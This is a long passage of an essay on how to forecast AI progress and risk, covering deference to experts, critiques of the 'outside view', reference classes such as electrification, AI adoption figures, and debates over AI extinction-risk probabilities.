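Deference can also make the crowd's estimate less accurate. In unpublished simulations, a commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, each announcing a mixture of the average so far and their own observation. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. If each announced guess is 90% the average so far and 10% the person's own observation, the first person's guess still makes up about two-thirds of the average after a hundred guesses. Other readers discussed a partial remedy, in which each person reports both a private impression and a considered belief that takes other people's views into account. Anyone can then average the impressions without counting the same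 opinion repeatedly.

Another objection is that following strong modesty may require rejecting it. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a shortened version of the essay, asked what a modest person should do if the experts on reasoning reject strong modesty. Lewis could exempt his rule from itself, but he would then have to explain why other well-argued rules don't get the same exemption.

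For AI, a modest person faces a more practical difficulty in deciding who the experts are. Machine learning researchers know the systems, economists know how technologies spread, and tournament forecasters have scored records on other questions. These groups disagree, and choosing among them takes the same kind of judgment as choosing a reference class for the event.

### One person's record

A forecaster's own past predictions form a narrower reference class than "people who disagree with experts", and a fairer one, because it allows for differences among dissenters. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of evidence. In the book, he describes disagreeing with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to develop a lesson on ignoring sunk costs. She wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened, while he wanted to write a careful script. He spent about two months on the script, and it failed. He concluded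 that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and resolved to avoid standing disagreements with her.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, turned the same kind of evidence on Yudkowsky. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote most of the post after an essay in which Yudkowsky treated human extinction from AI as nearly certain. He thought it reasonable for newcomers to defer to people they respect on the subject. But he counted several predictions against Yudkowsky:

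- Nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction.
- His own team would be able to build human-level AI before 2010.
- AI progress would be extremely abrupt, would happen in one place, and wouldn't need much computing power.

Garfinkel called Yudkowsky's record fairly mixed at best and thought that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. He concluded that people should take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously without giving his confident estimates undue weight.

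The list wasn't sampled from an agreed set of forecasts, which limits what anyone can infer from it. Three misses would be damning out of four dramatic forecasts but impressive out of forty. Yudkowsky's December 2008 post about AI would add a success, on the breadth of future systems, and a failure, on whether they could share what they had learned. His public bets are a clearer record because both sides fixed the terms in advance.

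The predictions also vary in relevance. Yudkowsky made the first two when he was about twenty, before most of the writing for which people defer to him, and the nanotechnology forecast wasn't about AI. The third counts for much more because he defended it at length, as an adult, on the question at issue. The part about computing power has clearly failed, since leading AI systems have needed enormous amounts of it. People still dispute whether progress will later become abrupt and local. Garfinkel wrote after the discussion that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

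Readers of the post also disagreed about how to use a record of overconfidence. Garfinkel gave overconfident forecasters less weight than better-calibrated researchers. One commenter preferred to correct for the overconfidence first and then give the corrected views significant weight. Suppose a forecaster says 90% about claims to which most people give 2%, and the claims come true 45% of the time. On the Brier score, where lower is better, he averages 0.90 and most people average 0.86. A listener who knew his record and read each 90% as 45% would score about 0.50. This correction only works if the record is long enough to show the 45%, and Yudkowsky's record of large claims about AI is short.

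### Ulcers and AIDS

Two medical dissenters from the 1980s show what each position would have recommended. Both disagreed with specialists about whether a microbe caused a disease.

Barry Marshall, a young hospital doctor in Perth, and the pathologist Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most stomach and duodenal ulcers, when specialists blamed acid and stress. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach. The theory proved correct, and the two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. Peter Duesberg, a Berkeley professor and member of the National Academy of Sciences, had done celebrated work on cancer-causing viruses. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and that drug use and other factors caused AIDS. He was wrong, and his ideas influenced South Africa's government, which delayed giving patients effective drugs.

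A layperson following Lewis would have rejected both claims, and been wrong about ulcers for roughly a decade but right about AIDS throughout. Someone who gave more weight to scientists with higher standing would have done worse, because Duesberg's standing was far higher than Marshall's. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of hero licenses, but it doesn't support trusting one's own reading of the arguments, since Duesberg was an able scientist whose articles persuaded many intelligent people.

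Tests of their particular claims showed which of the two men was right. In a trial that Marshall's group published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacterium, but in only 21% of those who had got rid of it. Among British people with severe haemophilia, those who had caught HIV from blood products were dying by the early 1990s at about ten times the rate of those without the virus. Drugs that attack HIV then cut American AIDS deaths by almost half in 1997.

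Marshall didn't need to be confident in the bacterial theory of ulcers to test it. A doctor who gave the theory only a 5% chance could still have thought it worth a trial, since ulcers were common and antibiotics were cheap. A modest scientist can therefore pursue an unpopular idea, which weakens the objection that modesty would stop progress. The younger Yudkowsky of the dialogue would not justify a project by a tiny chance of success, but a 5% chance is not that small.

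Patients in 1988 couldn't run the ulcer trials themselves, and most people who read about AI can't test claims about it either. It is reasonable for them to start by deferring to specialists, at least where the specialists agree, and to defer less if a dissenter's earlier predictions were correct. A dissenter who forecasts an abrupt takeoff can't offer a test like the one-year ulcer trial unless the same theory also predicts something that should happen sooner.

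## The proposal to stop saying "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) proposes that people stop saying "outside view" and instead name the method they are using. A forecaster who looks up the overruns on 46 rail projects is taking the outside view, but by about 2020 many rationalists would also have used the phrase for telling a dissenter to trust the specialists, or for doubting a prediction because it sounds like science fiction.

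### Tabooing a word

The verb "taboo" comes from a party game in which a player has to get a partner to say a word such as "baseball" without using related words like "sport", "bat" or "pitch". In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Yudkowsky recommends doing the same in arguments. Suppose two people disagree about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest. If neither may say "sound", one will say that the fall makes the air vibrate and the other that nobody hears it, and they will find that they agree. But if they disagree about whether Socrates will die after drinking hemlock, changing the words won't settle it, because they expect different things to happen.

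Yudkowsky also ruled out synonyms and newly invented words, since either could hide the same confusion. He guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that we'd have artificial intelligence in thirty years. He thought they might disagree a great deal if they had to describe what they expected without words like "computers" or "think". LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* compares the technique to what philosophers call unpacking, which means replacing a doubtful term with a description of its parts.

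People can misuse the technique. One LessWrong commenter described someone who asks an opponent to explain the colour red, gets no good answer, and concludes that there was nothing to explain. The commenter advised caution before declaring any word useless, because even misleading words have survived for a reason.

### Kokotajlo's two lists

About two years earlier, Kokotajlo had reviewed Tetlock's *Superforecasting* and the research behind it, and had recommended using the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined". Even then he noted that the tournament questions were mostly about politics and covered at most the next few years, so the results weren't direct evidence of how well the method works for AI. By 2021 he thought the concept was doing his community more harm than good.

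Kokotajlo's essay begins with an unnamed person's remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, so anyone trying to understand one has to use the outside view. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. A commenter defended the remark, arguing that without past takeoffs, forecasters lack a good causal model even more than they lack similar cases. Kokotajlo answered that causal models often work in completely new situations, such as the first Moon landing. But the engineers who planned the landing relied on physics tested for centuries, and no theory of AI takeoff has a comparable record.

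He then listed what he had heard people describe as the outside view, relying on what he called a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people:

- Reference class forecasting.
- Trend extrapolation, such as dating AGI by continuing the growth of world output.
- "Foxy" aggregation, which means using several methods and averaging the answers with weights chosen by intuition. The name comes from Tetlock's "foxes", the experts who drew on many ideas.
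- Bias correction, such as expecting AGI later than one otherwise would because one's friends are unusually excited about AI.
- Deference to a large group, such as the experts in a survey, the traders in a market, or academics in general.
- The anti-weirdness heuristic, which gives a claim a low probability because it sounds strange.
- Priors, or starting probabilities, including those that come from a gut feeling.
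- Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines.

He made a second list, of what people called the inside view:

- A "gears-level" model, which explains how the parts of a thing work together to produce the result.
- Any model at all.
- Deference to a few trusted people.
- Intuition from imagining something in detail.
- Trend extrapolation, when it comes with an argument for following that particular trend.
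- Expertise in a subject, such as neuroscience.
- Cotra's timelines model again.

Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated when AGI would arrive by asking how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. Kokotajlo said her model could count as an inside view compared with a forecast that just extends a graph of world output, and as an outside view compared with trusting Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

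One commenter suggested that the term is relative, and that people use it for whatever relies less on details than the current discussion does. If engineers are discussing how a chip works, Moore's law is an outside view. If the discussion is already about a long-run trend, the outside view might be a general doubt that we live at an exceptional moment in history. This explains why Cotra's model is on both lists. It also means that saying "on the outside view" tells a listener very little about the speaker's evidence.

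### Credit from someone else's experiments

Kokotajlo's argument starts from the original meaning of "outside view". Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 paper described it as looking at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar". As far as Kokotajlo could tell, the term meant reference class forecasting, and *Superforecasting* used it the same way.

By 2021, he felt, only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved reference classes. He hadn't counted, but was going by his own conversations, mostly with people interested in AI. But one reader said that people usually made clear whether they meant a trend, an expert opinion or something else, and another had only ever understood the phrase to mean reference classes or trends.

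Kokotajlo had asked people what they meant when they said something was unlikely on the outside view. Sometimes they had a reference class and a dataset, such as the four classes Tom Davidson used to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. At other times they only meant that the idea sounded weird.

His more serious objection was that people trust the other methods because of evidence that supports only reference classes. Researchers found that students predict when they will finish their work with less bias when they apply their own past record, and that forecasters who use comparison classes tend to be more accurate. Neither result shows that people should defer to a crowd or distrust strange ideas. Those methods may still be good, but they need separate evidence.

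Bias correction is a less obvious case, because the original purpose of the outside view was to correct bias. Kokotajlo objected that people now decide by intuition how far to move an estimate, and consider only one of the biases that might affect it. He imagined someone who says that things usually take longer than expected, doubles their estimate, and admits that they ought to look for data.

The student experiments show why the data matter. The thesis writers predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5, so doubling their prediction to 67.8 brings it considerably closer. But the control group predicted 5.5 days for the computer tutorial and took 6.8, so doubling their prediction to 11 makes it much worse. A forecaster can't tell which kind of case they are in without looking at how similar predictions turned out.

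Kokotajlo wanted people to keep using reference classes. "I love reference classes!" he wrote, and he thought every method on both lists was right for some situation, even the anti-weirdness heuristic. He objected only to putting them under one name.

### When strangeness counts as evidence

In the comments, one reader defended the anti-weirdness heuristic as a kind of reference class forecasting. If a stranger hands you a flyer claiming that the government can treat cancer with entangled particles but political elites are hoarding them, you can reject the claim without knowing any physics, because nearly all weird claims on flyers are false. The reader conceded that Tetlock's forecasters probably almost never reasoned this way, so their results are not strong evidence for the heuristic.

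The heuristic depends on how much more often false claims sound strange than true ones. Suppose half the false claims on flyers sound strange, but only one in twenty true ones do. Then strangeness cuts the odds that a claim is true by a factor of ten. Claims about technology fifty years ahead are different, since an accurate description of 1970 would have sounded bizarre in 1920. If 80% of false claims and 60% of true ones about the distant future sound strange, strangeness lowers the odds by only a quarter.

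A claim that AGI will arrive within five years is somewhere in between. Most five-year periods bring nothing so startling, so the claim's strangeness should count against it more than it would over fifty years. But many of the people making the claim build AI systems, and we can infer little about them from the record of flyers.

### Weighting methods by intuition

Kokotajlo also objected to a recipe he had seen others follow and had sometimes followed himself. The forecaster uses some outside-view methods, adds some inside-view methods if they feel expert enough, and combines the results with weights that feel right. People treated this as the lesson of the forecasting tournaments, but Tetlock advises everyone, expert or not, to start from an actual base rate and adjust it for the particulars.

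Sorting forecasting methods into two groups can change the forecast even without new evidence. Suppose the estimated chance of AGI by some date is 20% from a reference class, 20% from a survey, 5% from the anti-weirdness heuristic, and 60% from a causal model. Someone who averages the first three into an "outside view" of 15%, then weights that equally with the causal model, gets 37.5%. Weighting all four methods equally gives about 26%. The evidence doesn't dictate either weighting, and a forecaster who thinks in terms of two views may not notice having chosen one.

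In a reply to a reader, Kokotajlo tentatively ranked Tetlock's procedure first, pure intuition last, and the two-group recipe in between. He thought the recipe was better than intuition because it at least makes people consider several arguments before they decide. But he thought any other way of dividing the methods into two groups would probably do about as well.

The reader replied that the division helps non-experts because it lets them give most of the weight to the outside view. Kokotajlo preferred more specific advice. He thought non-experts should defer more, trust their own models and intuitions less, and rely more on reference classes only if they have good ones. He thought reference classes that are really loose analogies would probably mislead them.

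### One sentence rewritten four ways

"On the outside view, AGI soon is unlikely" could mean any of these:

| Method | What the speaker could say instead | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | "Few technologies that experts thought were ten years away arrived within ten years." | A list of such technologies, chosen without regard to how they turned out, with dates |
| Trend extrapolation | "World output has grown by a few per cent a year for decades, and it isn't speeding up." | Growth figures, and a reason to expect growth to speed up before AGI arrives and not only afterwards |
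| Deference | "Most AI researchers think AGI is decades away, and I trust them." | A recent survey, and some sign that these researchers forecast well |
| Anti-weirdness heuristic | "AGI soon sounds like science fiction." | Evidence that claims this strange, from similar sources, seldom come true |

A listener can argue with each of these, for example by questioning the list of technologies or asking how AI researchers' earlier forecasts turned out. With the original sentence, they would first have to find out what the speaker meant.

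When "outside view" means deferring to experts, the term "AGI" may also need to be replaced with something more specific. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo's own forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, reports that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition of AGI.

Kokotajlo also suggested "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or weak similarities, and "independent impression" for what you would think if you weren't deferring to anyone. Lewis's critics wanted people to report that impression separately from the view they hold after deferring. He also allowed "wild guess". For "priors", Kokotajlo asked people to say whether the number came from a reference class, a model or intuition, because a reader of a draft had pointed out that "on priors" can be as vague as "on the outside view".

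### Objections from the reviews

In LessWrong's annual review, where readers reassess older posts, one reviewer thought *Taboo "Outside View"* was reasonable and well written but disagreed with its main point. The reviewer had found the distinction between inside and outside views extremely helpful and thought that many of the uses on Kokotajlo's lists were legitimate. The reviewer also argued that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" all the time, but nobody proposes giving up those words.

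The reviewer also thought Kokotajlo had misunderstood tabooing. In Yudkowsky's essay, people drop a word to find out what they mean by it, but Kokotajlo had asked them to drop this one permanently. The reviewer would have asked people only to consider a more specific term before saying "outside view", and to ask others what they meant by it. The reviewer remembered "taboo the outside view" as a slogan that tended to make conversations worse.

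Kokotajlo called the milder version very sensible but stood by his own. He replied that a general term saves time if it picks out a useful category and people agree on what it means, but he doubted that "outside view" met either condition. He asked for examples of the harm, since other people had told him the slogan helped, and suggested that ideally someone would poll the community. Each was relying on a handful of remembered conversations to judge whether the slogan helped or harmed.

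Another reviewer agreed with Kokotajlo that calling Hanson's growth forecast an outside view had made it sound stronger than it was, but still used the terms. This reviewer thought the two lists differed meaningfully, because the outside methods involve looking for patterns, while the inside methods involve examining mechanisms and making specific claims about how things work. Using the words this way needn't imply that either kind of reasoning is better or scientifically endorsed.

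This describes most of the items well, and it is close to the original distinction between forecasting from cases and forecasting from causes. But it doesn't fit trusting a few people, which is on the inside list, or trusting many, which is on the outside list, because neither involves looking at a mechanism. Kokotajlo had conceded in the essay that the lists might follow some pattern. He objected that you could shuffle the items into other equally principled divisions, and that nobody had shown that this one helps to tell good forecasts from bad.

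The reader who defended the anti-weirdness heuristic suggested the smaller change of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to remind people that other reference classes exist. The same reader thought that if people rely on outside views too much, it would be better to argue against that directly than to ban the phrase.

This reader also gave an example of a broad outside view that people had neglected. Some years earlier, many people interested in AI had been saying that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched the computing power of insect brains, so human-level AI would arrive once computers matched the human brain, which might be soon. But researchers had been comparing AI to insects for decades. Hans Moravec did it in a 1988 book, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had roughly reached insect-level intelligence in the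 1970s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had built a research programme around starting with insect-like machines. The reader thought these earlier comparisons should have made people more suspicious of the new one.

Someone else objected that Bostrom's remark looked like a quip and that his point, that early AI failed for lack of computing power, had held up well. The first reader conceded that it might have been a quip and said that the old cases matter less the more carefully people test the new claim. A class of three cases, one of them possibly a joke, is weak evidence, but the other person could see this only because the first reader had named them.

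### Would a new name help?

In the comments, Yudkowsky predicted that people who took Kokotajlo's advice would just start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". They would pick a class that gave the answer they wanted, claim to be following Tetlock, and accuse anyone who disagreed of using the inside view. As in his 2010 post, he said that if a new case differs more from the old ones than they differ from each other, the forecaster is only making an analogy. In the experiments that support the outside view, he said, the new case came from "really actually the same bag" as the old ones.

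Kokotajlo accepted this and added "analogy" to his replacement terms. But he still thought the more specific name would make bad reasoning easier to spot, because it prompts people to ask which class the speaker is using and why it is the best one.

The 2010 dispute suggests that he was partly right. Taw and Hanson both named their classes, which let a reader notice that taw's consisted of things that had never happened before. The two sides still didn't agree, because they had no accepted way to choose between classes.

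Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had drawn too sharp a line. Even to predict how late your Christmas presents will be, you have to assume that this year resembles earlier ones and decide whether to count the last ten years or your whole adult life. Choosing a reference class for AI is much harder, but the commenter saw this as a difference of degree. The commenter also didn't think reference classes were easier to abuse than other methods.

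### The terms in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo still avoids the terms. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model of AI progress, which he described as "gearsy". He added that some people might call it "inside-viewy", a term he dislikes.

The same post goes through five ways to forecast AGI, each under its own name:

- trusting experts
- intuition informed by arguments
- extending the growth of AI companies' revenue
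- extending the growth of computing power until it matches an estimate based on the brain
- extending AI systems' scores on tests of ability, which is the group's own approach

Its members' best guess is that extending measured trends has a better record than intuition alone. They don't present this as a finding about the outside view.

None of the five is reference class forecasting in the strict sense. The closest is a remark that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. The group replies with a causal argument that AI could be an exception because in principle it can do everything. The post doesn't discuss how often people made similar arguments for earlier sectors, which someone who trusts reference classes would want to know.

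The group still adjusts its model's results by judgment. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, moved the model's median date for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He had made a similar correction to the group's previous model and later thought he had been right to. In Kokotajlo's terms this is bias correction, based on one earlier case. But Lifland gives the size of the adjustment and his reasons, so a reader who disagrees can undo it.

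Other people kept using the old terms. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the main discussion site for effective altruists, mentions the proposal to avoid them but keeps both in its title. It also gives two more meanings. Some people use "inside view" for an opinion based only on one's own reasoning, and "outside view" for one that takes other people's opinions into account. Others use the terms for a first-person and a third-person perspective, as when the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked whether to explain depressed patients' behaviour by the choices they experience themselves making or by their brain chemistry.

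People were still linking to Kokotajlo's essay on LessWrong in June 2026, but a link doesn't show whether the writer follows his advice. Nobody seems to have checked his 20% figure. A researcher could sample a few hundred LessWrong posts from before and after 2021 and sort each use of "outside view" by the method it refers to. That would miss the spoken conversations Kokotajlo mostly relied on, but it would show whether people who write the phrase usually have a set of past cases in mind.

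## Defences of base rates against causal arguments about AI

People who give little weight to causal stories about AI do so for three reasons. Some think AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, and will change the world at roughly the same pace. Some think AI belongs in no useful class, so nobody can justify a precise probability that it will cause a catastrophe. Others think long chains of reasoning about the future have failed so often that they should count for little against history. Writers often switch between these claims, even though someone who compares AI to electricity can forecast from the comparison, while someone who thinks AI compares to nothing has no more reason to call the risk low than high.

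### A technology like electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known case for putting AI in a reference class of familiar technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the term includes technologies with large effects. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can and should stay in control of it. The essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers have since treated the two as rivals.

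"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into four stages. With language models, researchers first invent the method, and companies then build products on it, such as a code editor with a model inside. Individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. A company can put a better model into its product almost at once, but a hospital that needs a new liability rule before it can rely on the product has to wait for the rule, however good the model is.

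Electricity is a favourite precedent, thanks to a study by the economic historian Paul David. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Electricity took about 40 years to reach 50%. Factory owners gained almost nothing at first, because they replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the overhead shafts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came once they gave every machine its own motor, removed the shafts, and laid out single-storey factories in the order the work required. Steam was slower still. An IMF (2025) article cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved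 engine.

AI has been adopted slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, organisations that predict crime, insurance losses or child abuse mostly use decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked variables. One reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis-prediction tool that had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in 2021 outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases at one hospital system.

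In a better-known example from 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. The Mayo Clinic has since expanded its radiology staff by 55%, according to Prospect magazine. Hinton made a causal argument about reading images and largely ignored the rest of a radiologist's job, much as the people who predicted the success of time-sharing had ignored the inconvenience of sharing a computer. However, people retell his forecast because it failed, and one failure doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

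In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, not a specific forecast of its effects. So the leading defence of this reference class is partly an inside view, as Yudkowsky said Hanson's was. People who accept the class can still disagree about which cases in it matter most. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification deserves no more weight than the great postwar productivity boom, which no radical new technology drove, or the information technology boom, which faded disappointingly early. A forecaster who starts from electrification expects a slow start and a large payoff, while one who starts from computers may expect the payoff to stop after a decade.

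Other critics say that AI, as Narayanan himself describes it, doesn't fit the reference class. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that he expects AI to automate more and more of people's jobs, and objects that this is nothing like the internet. *Lab vs. Life* says the slow forecast assumes that each round of AI progress must wait until the last one is widely deployed, because developers learn from use. An AI with good general skills might need much less of this feedback. The history of electrification can't be used to test that assumption, because dynamos couldn't help design better dynamos.

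Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design, so even self-improving AI would run into slow institutions. But they acknowledge in a note to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Is AI spreading at that speed?

The reference class gives a rough prediction about adoption that people can already check. By late 2025, half of American workers told Gallup they had used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily. The Pew Research Center found in September 2025 that 21% of workers used it for at least some of their work. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that nearly 40% of working-age Americans were using generative AI in 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. That is about twice the share who used the internet at the same stage.

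In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites the 40% alongside the share of working hours that AI assisted with, which was only 0.5% to 3.5%. He is right that trying a tool once isn't the same as reorganising a job around it. David's factory figure also measures use, so it is fairer to compare it with the share of working hours, and then AI adoption looks fast. Electricity supplied less than 5% of factory drive 17 years after Edison opened his first large power station, while AI had reached as much as 3.5% of working hours two years after ChatGPT. The gap shrinks if AI's start is dated to 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests. An hour in which someone consults a chatbot is also a much looser measure of use than an hour in which a motor does the work.

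Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, on the same Census Bureau question. If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, it will reach 50% in a little under five years. That would be much faster than factories' adoption of electricity, though using AI for something is a low bar. Large firms use AI far more than small ones, so the share of firms using it understates the share of people who work where it is used.

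Some of the evidence in the guide has held up poorly. The guide says that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but had grown to only 200 million a year later. By August 2025, a month before the guide appeared, OpenAI was reporting about 700 million weekly users. The guide also says that less than 1% of users chose "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released the first one. That figure covered only people on the free plan, and it rose to 7% within days of the launch of GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. The obstacle seems to have been that few people opened the menu for choosing a model. This supports the distinction between models and products, but it also shows that some barriers to diffusion can disappear within a week.

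The guide's evidence about doctors is better. A majority of them told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had argued in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was spreading quickly even in such professions. Narayanan and Kapoor found it telling that the two camps disagreed so much about the present, for which at least some data exists.

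In late 2025, members of both camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", roughly an AI that can do nearly everything a capable person can. Strong AGI, they agreed, would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that it may not arrive this decade, and that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

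The 2026 adoption figures are of limited use for choosing between the camps, since both expect AI to spread like a normal technology for now. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the abrupt change starts inside AI companies, when AI takes over most of their research. A survey of businesses such as dentists and builders' merchants would detect it late. Slow adoption is evidence against the prediction that ordinary firms would hand over their work to AI by 2026, but it is weak evidence about what would follow if AI could replace AI researchers.

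### No class, no number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that such an estimate is right.

Inductive estimates come from past cases, as when an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers. Choosing another sensible reference class might change the insurer's answer by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept Tetlock's point that even a Greek exit from the eurozone belongs to several usable classes, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears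 on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A deductive estimate comes from a model that everyone trusts. Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroids are the only extinction risk that can be estimated this way, in combination with past data. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasts that start from the computing power of the human brain look similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor think their assumptions are far shakier, and these forecasts don't address loss of control.

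"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that, without a suitable reference class or an established theory, estimates of extinction risk from AI are subjective, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". A 2022 forecasting tournament asked for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. After participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, while the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38%.

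Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparing forecasters' track records could never reveal a habit of overestimating small risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one question in a hundred. The expected difference in Brier score on those questions is about 0.01², so the average gap over all questions is around 0.01³, or a millionth. Each score also depends on luck, with a variance of about 0.1, and luck averages out only with the square root of the number of questions. Showing that F is better would therefore take on the order of 1/0.01⁶ questions, or a trillion. With a logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million.

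This goes too far, because they gave F and G different sets of questions. If both answer the same questions, as people do in a tournament, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event with less than a 1% chance, roughly 1,000 are enough. Larger errors can be detected with fewer questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that almost never happen. If the 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so if none did, that would be strong evidence against the forecasts. A tournament organiser could run that test, but the questions would have to be about things like bank failures and earthquakes, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI. The lack of a similar class is therefore a bigger problem for track records than the number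 of questions needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules encourage forecasters to pick the top of their range, since the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero to something that happens. But an estimate near the top of the range can be unbiased. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should say about 0.5%, because that is how often such an event would occur.

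They argue from legitimacy and don't claim to know that the risk is small. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one. They also say that governments should act, but should prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. One reader answered that uncertainty cuts both ways. Their essay also says that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, which is itself a causal forecast about an event without precedent. Another reader asked what the probability is conditional on. For an asteroid, one can estimate the chance of disaster if nobody tries to prevent it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so nobody can easily say what "no prevention" would mean.

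Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them. In 2024 they agreed with a forecast on the website Metaculus that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they considered a poor guide to whether AI can replace workers.

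### Distrust of long-range stories

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University like Hanson, relies less on any particular reference class than on people's failure to foresee the effects of great inventions. In a March 2023 blog essay, which The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he says that when printing was new, people couldn't foresee how it would change the world, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. He also thinks most living Americans have spent their lives "outside of history", with little radical technological change, so they have no experience to draw on.

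Cowen also distrusts pessimistic stories in particular. Because destroying is easier than creating, he says, a story in which everything ends is easier to tell than one in which everything holds together, and people become more pessimistic the longer they talk about the future. The planning experiments suggest otherwise, at least for personal projects, since students who thought through their plans in detail became more optimistic. Detailed stories may exaggerate whichever ending the storyteller starts with. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) introduced a discussion in which Cowen argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state power because of an uncertain danger.

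Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of reasoning that since the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was safe just because they couldn't predict what it would do. He then tries to work out what Cowen could have meant.

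Perhaps Cowen meant that things rarely kill all of humanity, so only strong evidence should raise the estimated risk from AI. Alexander says that one could count a hundred major inventions since farming began, none of which killed everyone, and get a risk of about 0%, or count a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and get about 100%. The second class is a poor one, because one early human species often evolved into the next, but Alexander offers it only to show how easily one can find a rival class. Even the first class isn't very reassuring, because by Laplace's rule a hundred harmless inventions leave about a 1% chance that the next one kills everyone.

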